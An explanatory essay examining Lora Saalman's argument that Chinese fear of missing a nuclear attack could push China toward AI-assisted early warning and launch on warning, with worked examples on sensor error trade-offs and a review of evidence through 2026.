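# Lora Saalman on AI, China's fear of missing a nuclear attack, and escalation

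## The 2018 article and the two ways a warning system can fail

"Fear of false negatives: AI and China's nuclear posture" is an article by Lora Saalman in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangers of technology. Saalman argued that Chinese experts worry less about false alarms than about failing to see an attack that would destroy China's nuclear forces before China could use them. She thought this worry could lead China to use artificial intelligence and automation in those forces and in its early warning (the satellites, radars and analysis that detect an attack before it lands), and so make escalation more likely.

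The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Saalman's article on 24 April 2018, the second day of a week-long series on military AI that it ran with the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation. Of the five titles in the Bulletin's *An expert collection on the military applications of AI* (2018), only Saalman's mentions a country or nuclear weapons.

Saalman specialises in Chinese-language technical and military writing and is an Associate Senior Fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to her SIPRI biography, *Dr Lora Saalman*, she was the first American to earn a doctorate from the Department of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and she did all her coursework in Chinese. She was already studying Chinese technical journals before the AI article. In *Prompt Global Strike*, a paper on the US effort to build fast,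 precise, non-nuclear weapons of very long range, she reasoned that Chinese defence white papers had grown shorter and that technical journals now gave a clearer view of what the Chinese military feared and was building. For the 2018 article she surveyed 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. According to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, she found that the Chinese writers mostly wanted solutions to false negatives, unlike US military analysts. Kania (2020), in *Emerging technologies, emerging challenges*, named the article among the research she was building on, and Saalman (2026) still cites it in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

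### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an alarm when no attack is under way. A false negative is a real attack that the warning system misses or reports too late. A late report counts as a miss because a warning is useful only while someone can still act on it, which may be only minutes in a missile attack.

The standard example of a false positive is the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. At about half past midnight, the early-warning system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and his team checked the report against other intelligence but could not tell whether it was true. Petrov still told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he knew the limits of the equipment and the attack made no military sense to him. *Artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020),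 a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote, quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the system had registered sunlight passing through clouds as missiles. Petrov received a reprimand for not following protocol.

American systems have also given false alarms. On 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike, and the missile force received a preliminary warning. Officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack. A software simulation had somehow got into the live display. In June 1980, a single faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, in which the number of missiles displayed kept changing.

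No comparable list of missed attacks exists, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another. The record of errors is therefore skewed toward false alarms, and the literature may be too. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018), published in the same magazine and the same month as Saalman's article, opens with Petrov's false alarm.

### Why a small arsenal makes a missed attack look worse

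Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. An attacker who expects unacceptable damage in return has no reason to strike first. A disarming first strike aims to remove that ability by destroying a country's nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, before the country can use them. Specialists call the means of command NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It includes the people and systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces.

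A state can protect itself by making its weapons hard to destroy, hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers, or burying them in hardened silos. It can also adopt launch on warning, a policy of launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before it lands. The United States and the Soviet Union both adopted this policy during the Cold War. SIPRI recounts that both also automated parts of their early warning, hoping to get radar information to leaders sooner and give them more time to decide.

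China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. Saalman reports that two Chinese white papers repeated the pledge in 2025 and said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security". A state that means to keep this pledge cannot fire first, even if it fears losing its missiles, so its deterrent depends entirely on the weapons that would survive an adversary's strike.

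The size of China's arsenal matters a good deal here. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the total has more than doubled since 2019, which would put it under 300 around the time of Saalman's article. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed warheads, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*.

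Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack destroys 95% of a country's warheads and missile defences stop half of the rest. From an arsenal of 280, 14 warheads would survive the attack and 7 would get through the defences. From an arsenal of 1,800, 90 would survive and 45 would get through. Seven nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any country, but an attacker might hope to prevent all seven with slightly better intelligence. It could not sensibly hope to prevent all 45 that way. For the smaller power, a few minutes of warning in which to move launchers and alert commanders could determine whether it can still threaten to retaliate.

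Warhead numbers do not fully explain the fear, though. Acton (2018) describes both China and Russia as worried that they could not deter an American non-nuclear first strike, partly because US missile defences might intercept the missiles that survived it. He thought the United States was unlikely to have the same worry for the time being. Russia has this worry even though its arsenal is as large as the American one, so the fear must also depend on what a state thinks its adversary can find and hit.

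The no-first-use pledge also gives China a reason to fear false alarms. A state that launches on a true warning has kept its pledge, since the other side fired first, but a state that launches on a false one has broken it and started a nuclear war. A country in China's position therefore has strong reasons to fear both missed attacks and false alarms, and which its experts fear more is an empirical question. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may bring risks of both false positives and false negatives, and that fears about second-strike credibility may push a state towards launch on warning.

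### What each error costs in terms of the other

An invented example makes the relation between the errors exact. None of the figures describes a real system.

A sensor catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, such as space launches or odd reflections. One event in 100,000 is an attack. The chance that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

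About 0.9% of alarms are correct, even though the sensor errs on only one harmless event in a thousand. Harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily that even this low error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

The operators now turn up the sensitivity, so the sensor catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. Missed attacks fall by half, but the share of alarms that are real drops to about 0.1%.

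Alternatively, they buy a second sensor that performs as well as the original and errs independently of it, and act only when both register an attack. Both will give a false alarm for the same harmless event once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001), so an alarm is now right about 89% of the time. Both will detect the same attack 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so missed attacks rise from 10% to 19%. They could also use the opposite rule and raise the alarm when either sensor registers an attack. The table shows the outcomes for 100 million events, including 1,000 attacks.

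| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, normal setting | 900 | 100 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| One sensor, sensitive setting | 950 | 50 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, both required | 810 | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Two sensors, either sufficient | 990 | 10 | 199,898 | 0.5% |

The US military follows a version of the "both required" rule called dual phenomenology, under which two physically different kinds of sensor must each confirm an attack before retaliation. These are mainly infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's plume, and ground radars, which detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds may fool a satellite, but it will not produce a missile track on radar. It is uncertain whether China has such a requirement.

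The 89% figure holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, the joint false alarms in the example rise from 100 to about 1,100, and an alarm is right only about 42% of the time. The 1979 false alarm had a shared cause of this kind. Three command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement was not evidence of one because the same simulation was behind all three displays. The raw readings from satellites and radars revealed the mistake.

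With the same sensors, a state can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. In the example, moving from "both required" to "either sufficient" catches 180 more attacks and adds about 200,000 false alarms, or some 1,100 for each additional attack caught. The looser rule is worth having only for a government that considers a missed attack at least 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens between the alarm and the order to fire. It may well be reasonable if an alarm merely wakes some officers and sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons. It is hard to see how it could be if an alarm leads straight to a launch, since a false alarm would then start a nuclear war.

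How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how likely the state thinks an attack is. If one event in 1,000 is an attack during a severe crisis, instead of one in 100,000, an alarm from the original single sensor is right about 47% of the time, even though the equipment has not changed. An officer in Petrov's position who believed war was coming would have more reason to trust the screen. If that belief were mistaken, he would be more likely to pass a false alarm up the chain.

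A better sensor or a better classifier (the software that sorts attacks from harmless events) avoids this trade-off because it can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. One that caught 95% of attacks and gave false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless events would miss half as many attacks as the original sensor and give a tenth as many false alarms. Nearly 9% of its alarms would be correct. Some of these improvements, however, leave a leader less time to act. In a 2021 study that Richter and Tom describe, three Chinese researchers proposed combining several successive scans to reduce false alarms, and each additional scan takes up some of that time.

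This problem draws planners to AI. Messmer points out that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than a human and analyse data more comprehensively, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. The main obstacle, she says, is that there is little data from nuclear crises to train a model on, and a system trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals. The lack of data makes false negatives harder to measure than false alarms, which operators can count every day in peacetime. Operators can test detection on space launches and missile trials, but not on an attack by an enemy who is jamming and deceiving them. No real operator has a figure like the 90% in the example, so a state that fears false negatives above all can't directly check whether a new system has eliminated them.

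### A nuclear weapon taken for a conventional one

In writing on nuclear risk, "false negative" can also mean mistaking a nuclear weapon for a non-nuclear one. Acton (2020) uses it this way in *Is It a Nuke?*, with "false positive" for the reverse. He writes about weapons that come in nuclear and non-nuclear versions, or that can carry either kind of warhead. The observer sees the weapon but misidentifies its warhead, whereas in Saalman's sense of "false negative" the observer fails to see the attack or sees it too late.

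Acton's main example is from the summer of 1962, when the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads for them. US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional. When the US military then drew up plans to invade Cuba, it seriously underestimated what the defenders could do. Acton sees two dangers in such errors. A state may begin a military operation that it would have avoided had it known the truth. It may also miss a nuclear deployment that the other side intended as a signal, and the other side may escalate further because it believes its message was ignored.

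Both dangers arise before any launch. Acton argues that after a launch, a false negative in his sense cannot add to the risk of escalation, because the victim believes the incoming weapon is less dangerous than it is. A missed attack in Saalman's sense can occur only after a launch, but much of its effect on policy comes beforehand, from the fear of it. The remedies also differ. More sensitive radars and satellites might relieve that fear, but they would have done little to help the analysts of 1962, who had already found the missiles.

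## Saalman's argument, premise by premise

Saalman's argument starts from the fear of a missed attack and has four premises:

1. Chinese technical writers on AI worry mainly about missing an attack, whereas American analysts worry mainly about false alarms.
2. The Chinese worry comes from stealthy, precise and fast US weapons, combined with doubts about China's own early warning.
3. The worry gives China a reason to put machine learning and autonomy into early warning, launch on warning, missile guidance and unmanned vehicles.
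4. These changes make escalation more likely, because leaders have less time to decide, false alarms have new causes, and adversaries cannot tell which weapons are nuclear.

The danger Saalman describes comes from what planners do in peacetime to avoid missing an attack, and it would exist even if the United States had no intention of striking.

Saalman returned to the argument several times in the two years after the *Bulletin* article. The EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* (2018) reproduces part of an interview she gave that November to *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Saalman (2019) collected essays by 13 experts after a workshop in Beijing and wrote chapters on hypersonic gliders and unmanned vehicles. In a short text for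 the East-West Center, a research organisation in Honolulu, Saalman (2020) extended the argument to any state with weak early warning and a small arsenal. AI appeals to such states, she wrote, because it might anticipate an attack faster and without human error.

### What 904 texts can show

The 904 texts were articles, papers and books on technology and strategy. In the 2019 volume, Saalman lists their main topics as finding and diagnosing faults, training and simulation, and collecting and processing data for remote sensing. She adds that none of this work is destabilising in itself. The fear of a missed attack is her reading of the assumptions behind the research, not one of the topics she lists. She does not say in that volume how many of the texts discuss missed attacks or false alarms.

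A count would help, because engineers who write about detection tend to write about misses. A paper on fault diagnosis usually offers a way to catch faults that older methods miss, regardless of its author's views on nuclear war. Saalman also compares different professions, contrasting largely technical Chinese evidence with the views of American military analysts. American radar engineers also publish methods for finding faint targets, and a survey of their papers might make the United States look just as afraid of missing something.

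Saalman's 2019 chapter does not compare Chinese papers on detection with a matching American sample. If 70% of such papers in every country were mainly about catching more targets, the same percentage in a Chinese sample would not be evidence of Chinese fears. It would be evidence of a difference if the American figure were only 40%.

Chinese engineers do write about false alarms. Richter and Tom cite two studies, from 2019 and 2020, by researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy and other parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. One examined what triggers false alarms in infrared warning satellites, and the other reviewed ways to suppress them. These researchers are unusually close to the problem, but Saalman could not have included their studies because both appeared after her survey. The eight institutions she names as examples of her sources include an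 armoured forces academy and a fibre-optics laboratory, but not the Early Warning Academy.

In the EastWest Institute interview, Saalman said that Chinese military planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, especially one caused by false information entering their systems. She thought this partly explained China's interest in quantum encryption. Her claim is therefore about emphasis, and a few papers on false alarms do not refute it. But a claim about emphasis depends even more on the missing count. When the interviewer asked whether a missed attack was the Chinese leadership's biggest fear, she described a concern that had taken many forms over the years, and did not rank it against others.

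### From technical journals to nuclear posture

Even a carefully counted survey of engineers' journal articles would not establish China's nuclear doctrine, because engineers do not decide who may order a launch or how much evidence that person must have.

Saalman first defended her method in her 2014 study of Chinese writing on US long-range strike weapons. She wrote that Chinese science professors often hold other posts and choose their students' dissertation topics, and that many of those students go on to work in nuclear and missile programmes. She added that research institutes had begun to absorb strategy departments, so papers that once covered only mechanics now discussed what a weapon was for. In the 2018 interview she called capabilities "the ultimate arbiter of intent", because official Chinese terms are vague and policy documents lag behind the weapons.

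Her work on hypersonic gliders is the best support for this defence, because in this case the journals were a good guide to what China was building. A rocket releases such a glider at the edge of space, and the glider then manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. For the 2019 volume, Saalman reviewed over 300 Chinese articles from a database of 3,000 on hypersonic and AI research. (An earlier version of the chapter appeared in a US Defense Department collection, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues.) She recalled that a decade earlier Chinese authors had mostly asked how to counter such gliders. Now only one of the hundreds of texts she surveyed dealt explicitly with intercepting them, and the great majority were about getting through missile defences. China had meanwhile tested its own glider in January 2014.

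They are a poorer guide to how China would use it. Saalman cited the phrase "rapid response" in China's 2015 military strategy as a reason to expect more AI in Chinese forces. The 2019 white paper omitted the phrase, and she then argued from technical writing, including 400 newer texts, that the idea survived in practice. She may have been right, but if the phrase's presence supports her argument and its absence barely weakens it, official documents can hardly ever count against her.

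Saalman also remarks that Chinese technical writers barely discuss keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act without a person's decision. This claim has a similar weakness. Her source is a 2017 conference paper on data links for drones, and there is no reason to expect a paper on that topic to discuss who authorises a nuclear launch. Saalman herself said in the interview that she was encouraged when a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, called a human in the loop necessary.

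### A strike that arrives before the warning

The Chinese fear centres on Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a US programme that Saalman had studied earlier. American officials often described its goal as hitting any target on Earth within an hour, but Saalman noted in 2014 that none of the technology then receiving substantial funding could do that. Her earlier study drew on about 1,000 Chinese articles, including every one she found that mentioned the programme and a random selection of 358 on hypersonic and precision technology.

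Chinese authors used the name far more broadly than Americans did, applying it to the X-37B, an unmanned US spaceplane, and to several kinds of missile. They also described the programme as a spear that would destroy most of China's missiles, and US missile defence as a shield that would stop the rest. Researchers at an aerospace institute in Beijing wrote that nuclear weapons had become "decorative", while the new conventional weapons were easy to use. On this view, the United States might actually carry out a disarming strike, because it could do so without breaking the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

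China's weak early warning was a recurring theme in these articles, and most authors doubted that China could easily detect or intercept a glider. Part of the reason is geometry. A ground radar cannot see below the horizon, so it picks up a low-flying object later than a high-flying one. If *R* is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and *h* the object's altitude, and if we ignore the slight bending of radar beams in the atmosphere, the object comes into view at a ground distance of

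d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

A ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km comes into view about 3,360 km away and, at a ground speed of 5.5 km per second, would arrive around ten minutes later. A glider at 40 km comes into view only about 710 km away and, at 3 km per second, would arrive in four minutes, even though it is much slower. These speeds and altitudes are illustrative. Infrared satellites could help a great deal because they would detect the rocket that launches the glider.

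Saalman's argument depends on what Chinese analysts believed, so it holds even if the weapon they feared hardly existed. She agrees that they often overestimated how far the American projects had come. They also treated cancelled projects as evidence of what Washington still wanted. If Chinese analysts assume that no American programme ever truly ends, the United States will find it hard to reassure them by ending one.

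A more awkward problem is that the weapons these authors feared are conventional. Saalman pointed out that if the United States attacked Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons, Beijing would have to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear ones, despite its no-first-use pledge. Earlier warning would let leaders consider that decision before the missiles landed, but it wouldn't settle it, and they might not know whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Launch on warning therefore makes much more sense as a response to the fear of a nuclear strike than to the fear of a conventional one.

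Chinese writers also worry that the United States could find China's mobile missiles, a problem that even a perfect warning system would not solve. In the 2019 volume, Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, argued that the United States could use AI to learn where the missiles deploy, which routes they take and where they would launch from. An attacker who knew this could strike with much more confidence. Saalman says in her introduction that Li echoes the concern about false negatives, but a false negative is a failure to detect an attack, and Li fears that the United States will find the launchers.

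The remedies differ as well. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarised in 2026, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University shared Li's worry and suggested that a threatened state could attack the enemy's sensors, deceive them or harden its own silos. None of these steps requires faster warning. A defender of Saalman could reply that the two fears reinforce each other. If a state can no longer hide its launchers, it may conclude that it must fire them before they are hit, which requires warning. This is a good reply, but it works only if the state has already given up on hiding and hardening its missiles.

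In 2019 Saalman wrote that China's fear of missing a nuclear attack mirrors misgivings in Russia, citing a 2006 paper on Russian reactions to the US programme. In 2020 she wrote that both countries were concerned about gaps in their early warning. This supports her view that American weapons are a cause of the fear, since two quite different states reacted to them in a similar way. But the comparison also creates a problem for her point about ambiguous payloads.

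### From the fear to the machines

Fear of missing an attack does not by itself lead a state to use AI. Launch on warning is decades older than modern machine learning, and a state can improve its warning by building more radars. In 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, described the causation the other way round, with China's movement towards launch on warning giving it more reason to use AI on warning data.

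In the EastWest Institute interview, Saalman said there was no sign that China, or most other nuclear powers, would put AI directly into a nuclear platform. She thought AI was more likely to be used in supporting functions such as early warning, tracking, targeting and advice to commanders. She called China's plans for AI in nuclear command "opaque at best". Her 2019 chapter refers only to "allegations" of automated launch on warning.

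There is much more evidence for gliders and unmanned vehicles, but they have the least to do with missing an attack. In the glider research, neural networks help steer the vehicle. The forces on it change quickly at hypersonic speeds and are hard to model, so engineers train a network to estimate what their equations leave out. Saalman says the aim is to get past US missile defences. That may ease China's fear that those defences would stop its surviving missiles, but it doesn't help China see an attack coming.

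Unmanned vehicles fit her argument better because many are for surveillance. Saalman cites reports that the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a major supplier of underwater robots to the Chinese military, is developing extra-large unmanned submarines. Such vessels could watch American ships and submarines far from China's coast.

Saalman can treat glider research as a response to false negatives because she sometimes uses the term "false negative" very broadly. In the interview she said the basic worry was that another power's new technology or precision strike could catch China "off-guard". If being behind in technology counts as a false negative, almost any military research counts as a response to one. The argument is more informative if a false negative means only a missed attack. It then covers early warning, surveillance and launch on warning, but not the glider research, which becomes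 evidence about something else.

Saalman's most direct evidence about nuclear response comes from the Beijing workshop, where she reports that a Chinese expert called the automation of nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", reasoning that Russia and the United States were no longer the only countries considering launch on warning. The remark treats launch on warning as if it were automation, but it is a rule about when to fire, and humans can carry it out with telephones. Detection can also be automated without automating launch. A machine may classify a radar track while an officer checks the result and the country's leader alone decides whether to respond. A Japanese participant said that machine learning was still largely confined to observing, the first stage of a military decision.

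Saalman's reply, which she gave in the interview, is that a human might not have time to intervene in a fast exchange of strikes. Russian and American participants at the workshop raised the related danger of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A leader with four minutes and a single verdict on a screen might formally make the decision but in practice just approve the machine's verdict. How serious this is depends on whether the leader has to decide within those four minutes.

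### How the remedies could cause escalation

Workshop participants said both that AI could shorten decision times and that it could give people more time. Both can be true, because AI can speed up analysis but also lead a country to adopt a policy that leaves less time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, and analysts need seven of them to confirm the attack. If AI cuts this to two minutes, the leader has 13 minutes to decide instead of eight. But suppose the country had previously planned to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards, perhaps days later. If better warning persuades it to adopt launch on warning, a leader who used to have days now has 13 minutes.

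Saalman concludes that China's efforts to avoid missing an attack could themselves produce a false alarm. One cause she names is data poisoning, in which an enemy or a third party feeds a system misleading data. Another is making the sensors more sensitive. But a better classifier would miss fewer attacks without raising more false alarms, and Saalman accepts a version of this objection. She wrote in 2019 that if China could see more and trust its ability to retaliate, some of its insecurity about a surprise strike might ease.

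Saalman nevertheless doubts that better technology alone would be enough, because China's insecurity also rests on assumptions about US intentions. A defender could add that Chinese planners might distrust even an excellent warning system, since they would have no real attack to test it on, and might keep raising its sensitivity. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of better warning depend on the planners' state of mind. The same new radar could reassure some planners and lead others to put missiles on alert, and Saalman doesn't explain how to predict which will happen.

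The premise about ambiguous payloads has the weakest connection to AI. China had not made clear whether its DF-ZF glider would carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and US officials thought some of its other missiles could carry either. An adversary that saw one coming might assume it was nuclear. But the warhead is just as ambiguous if no neural network steers the missile. Russia, which on Saalman's account shares China's fear, has been much more open about giving its new weapons nuclear warheads, so something other than that fear must explain the difference. Saalman also allows that ambiguity might make the United States more careful. A defender of the premise could say that AI-assisted steering adds an uncertainty of its own, since a glider that can turn sharply conceals its target as well as its warhead.

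The last route to escalation, which Saalman stressed in 2020, is a collision involving unmanned vehicles, whether accidental or deliberate. It doesn't require an alarm. Her 2019 chapter says China could send swarms of small drones to track American vessels carrying low-yield nuclear missiles, and perhaps to intercept them. If a drone struck a submarine, the crew might not know whether it was an accident or an attack. Although China would have sent the drone to avoid being surprised, an American mistake could turn the collision into a war.

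## What Chinese forces and writings have shown since 2018

The Chinese authors Saalman read before 2018 mostly doubted that their country could see a fast attack coming. China has since built many of the sensors it lacked. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably added two early warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, both likely to carry infrared sensors. Satellites of this type reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which pick up ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably confirm the alert.

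### Early warning counterstrike

The Department believes China is joining these sensors to its missile silos to create an early warning counterstrike, the Chinese version of launch on warning. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. Analysts at the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, also judge in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) that China is likely adopting this posture. They think China still adheres to no first use, though its leaders would probably consider dropping the pledge if they faced an existential threat.

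If an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an alert four minutes after launch leaves 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and fire. The same alert leaves eight minutes if the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12 minutes to arrive.

This is strong evidence that China is moving towards launch on warning, as Saalman expected. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because launch on warning does not require AI and the Department does not mention AI in its account of the counterstrike. The Department also hedges nearly every statement with "probably" or "likely", and describes a capability that China is still trying to achieve.

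Chinese official language has moved the same way. The phrase "rapid response" was missing from the 2019 white paper but is back in the November 2025 one. Saalman quotes the new paper's list of what China's nuclear forces need: "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". The phrase's return supports her 2019 view that the idea had survived the omission, though the list does not include AI.

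The new satellites can detect the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, but the cruise missiles and stealth bombers that Chinese authors also feared are harder to detect because they give off much less heat. A 2020 Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, counts the detection of all of these weapons as strategic early warning. But Richter and Tom find that PLA researchers discuss cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly as targets to shoot down. They conclude that China probably doesn't intend to launch nuclear missiles on a warning of either. If they are right, the fear of stealthy weapons explains some of China's interest in better radars but little of its move towards launch on warning.

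### Whether a larger force should fear a miss less

China's arsenal has also grown. Zhang estimates it at 620 warheads, slightly above the count by Kristensen and colleagues. The Defense Department put it in the low 600s through 2024 and noted that production had slowed, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that the buildup is a response to China's main adversary changing from the Soviet Union to the United States. As late as 2019, most of China's warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Zhang says China was mainly worried that its force could not survive American strikes and get through American missile defences. This is good evidence for Saalman's claim that American weapons cause China's insecurity. But China responded by building more missiles, and it decided the size of the new force during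 the military reforms of 2015–16, before her article appeared.

Having more warheads should make China less afraid of missing a nuclear attack. If an attack destroyed 95% of its warheads and missile defenses intercepted half of the rest, as in the earlier illustration, 7 warheads would get through from an arsenal of 280, 15 from one of 600 and 25 from one of 1,000. The roughly 320 new silos also give an attacker more targets. Attacking each silo with two warheads would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

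Silos make warning more valuable because they cannot move. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. The country can launch all 100 if its warning works, but only 10 if it fails. If the same missiles were on mobile launchers and the attacker could find only 30, a missed attack would destroy at most 30. A country that moves from mobile launchers to silos therefore has more to lose from a missed attack, even if it owns more missiles.

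China has both kinds of launcher, so the two effects work in opposite directions. The Defense Department estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, very likely for early warning counterstrike. These missiles depend heavily on warning, so their planners would have good reason to keep worrying about missing an attack. Missiles on submarines at sea depend on warning much less. In July 2026 China fired what Kristensen and colleagues believe was a JL-2 submarine missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, its first test at full range. But Zhang lists the submarine force among the limits on China's buildup.

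Better sensors also cannot help if the missiles do not work. The Defense Department links corruption in Chinese military procurement to faulty lids on missile silos, and thinks investigations into the corruption may have led China's leaders to question how ready their nuclear forces are. Leaders who doubt their own forces might fear a surprise attack even with a perfect warning system.

### What Saalman's 2026 survey documents

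Saalman returned to AI in February 2026 with a survey of Chinese, Indian and American nuclear systems. She used official papers where she could, but for China she relied largely on technical, media and industry reports. Some of what she lists is based on contracts, tests or reported research, and much of the rest on her judgement of where AI would be useful.

| Area | What Saalman documents | What she infers |
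|---|---|---|
| Radar and early warning | In 2015 a state aerospace company began work on deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars | AI would help the missile force sift warning data and pass it on quickly |
| Hypersonic gliders | The Air Force Early Warning Academy reportedly worked on AI that predicts a glider's course | The DF-27 missile, which reportedly carries a glider, is a "prime candidate" for AI |
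| DF-26 missile | A precision-strike role, but no specific use of AI | AI pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | No specific use of AI | They may have automated aids to decision-making |
| Satellites | Orders in 2020 for image analysis and data fusion, and an AI-equipped satellite that identifies small objects with 95% precision | Much of this could serve nuclear planning and response |
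| Submarine-launched missiles | No mention in Chinese discussions of AI | None |

Saalman makes stronger claims in her summary than in the chapter. She writes in the summary that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance into the DF-26 and situational awareness into the bombers, but in the chapter she writes that AI "would" enhance the DF-26 and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

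In 2020 the PLA reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform", but its purpose was to detect cyber threats, not missiles. PLA researchers also connected an experimental military AI to the Chinese chatbots Ernie Bot and Spark to teach it about unpredictable human enemies, but this work was far removed from nuclear command.

The work on predicting a glider's course fits Saalman's 2018 argument best. Her sources feared failing to detect gliders, and the academy that trains China's early warning officers was reportedly using AI on the problem. The contracts support the broader claim that China is buying AI for surveillance that might also serve its nuclear forces. The survey contains no documented case of AI taking part in a launch decision.

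Saalman also cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre. In it, Wood, Stone and Corbett judged that nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. This matters more for escalation than most of the hardware. Skipping the headquarters in between would save time, but it might also leave fewer officers able to question a mistaken order.

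### One verdict from several sensors

China now has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to confirm an attack before it retaliates, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think it probably has no such rule. They argue that Chinese military writers value speed and that Chinese engineers are trying to combine readings from several sensors into a single assessment, a technique called data fusion. The 2020 textbook treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements and contains very little about false alarms. More recently, a director at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

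Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in western China, designed a system to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data from many sensors. In 2017 and 2018, other PLA-affiliated researchers used neural networks to combine several measured features of a missile into a single output.

Fusing sensor data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. The danger is that the people who receive the system's assessment may no longer be able to tell which sensors support it.

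An invented example shows how this could happen. A satellite reading is 100,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The radar sees nothing, which is ten times as likely if there is no attack. If the sensors err independently, the software can divide the first number by the second, so that the combined readings favour an attack by 10,000 to 1. In a crisis in which one event in 1,000 is an attack, the chance that this one is real is

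P(attack | both readings) = (10,000 × 0.001) / (10,000 × 0.001 + 0.999) ≈ 0.91

The screen shows a 91% chance of attack, although the radar has detected no missile. Under dual phenomenology, the lack of a radar track would have blocked retaliation. The calculation is sound if its inputs are right. But if the satellite detected a reflection its designers never anticipated, the 100,000 figure is badly wrong, and an officer who sees only the 91% cannot find the error.

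Richter and Tom accept that fusion is compatible with dual phenomenology. China could treat the fused verdict as advice and still require separate confirmation. It could also run one algorithm on satellite data and another on radar data, and compare the results. Richter and Tom say that either practice would count against their view, as would more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders, but they find few such signs in Chinese writing. Even separate algorithms might not be independent, because both might make the same mistake if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

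The lack of such signs may prove little, because China keeps its rules for nuclear use secret and a confirmation rule could well exist without appearing in its journals. Suppose an analyst begins undecided and thinks there is an 80% chance of finding no mention of the rule if China has it and a 95% chance if it does not. Finding no mention then raises the probability that China lacks the rule from 50% to only about 54%. The evidence about speed and fusion adds some support, but Richter and Tom say that it is difficult to be highly confident. They conclude only that China does not seem to be pursuing a robust version of the rule as a priority.

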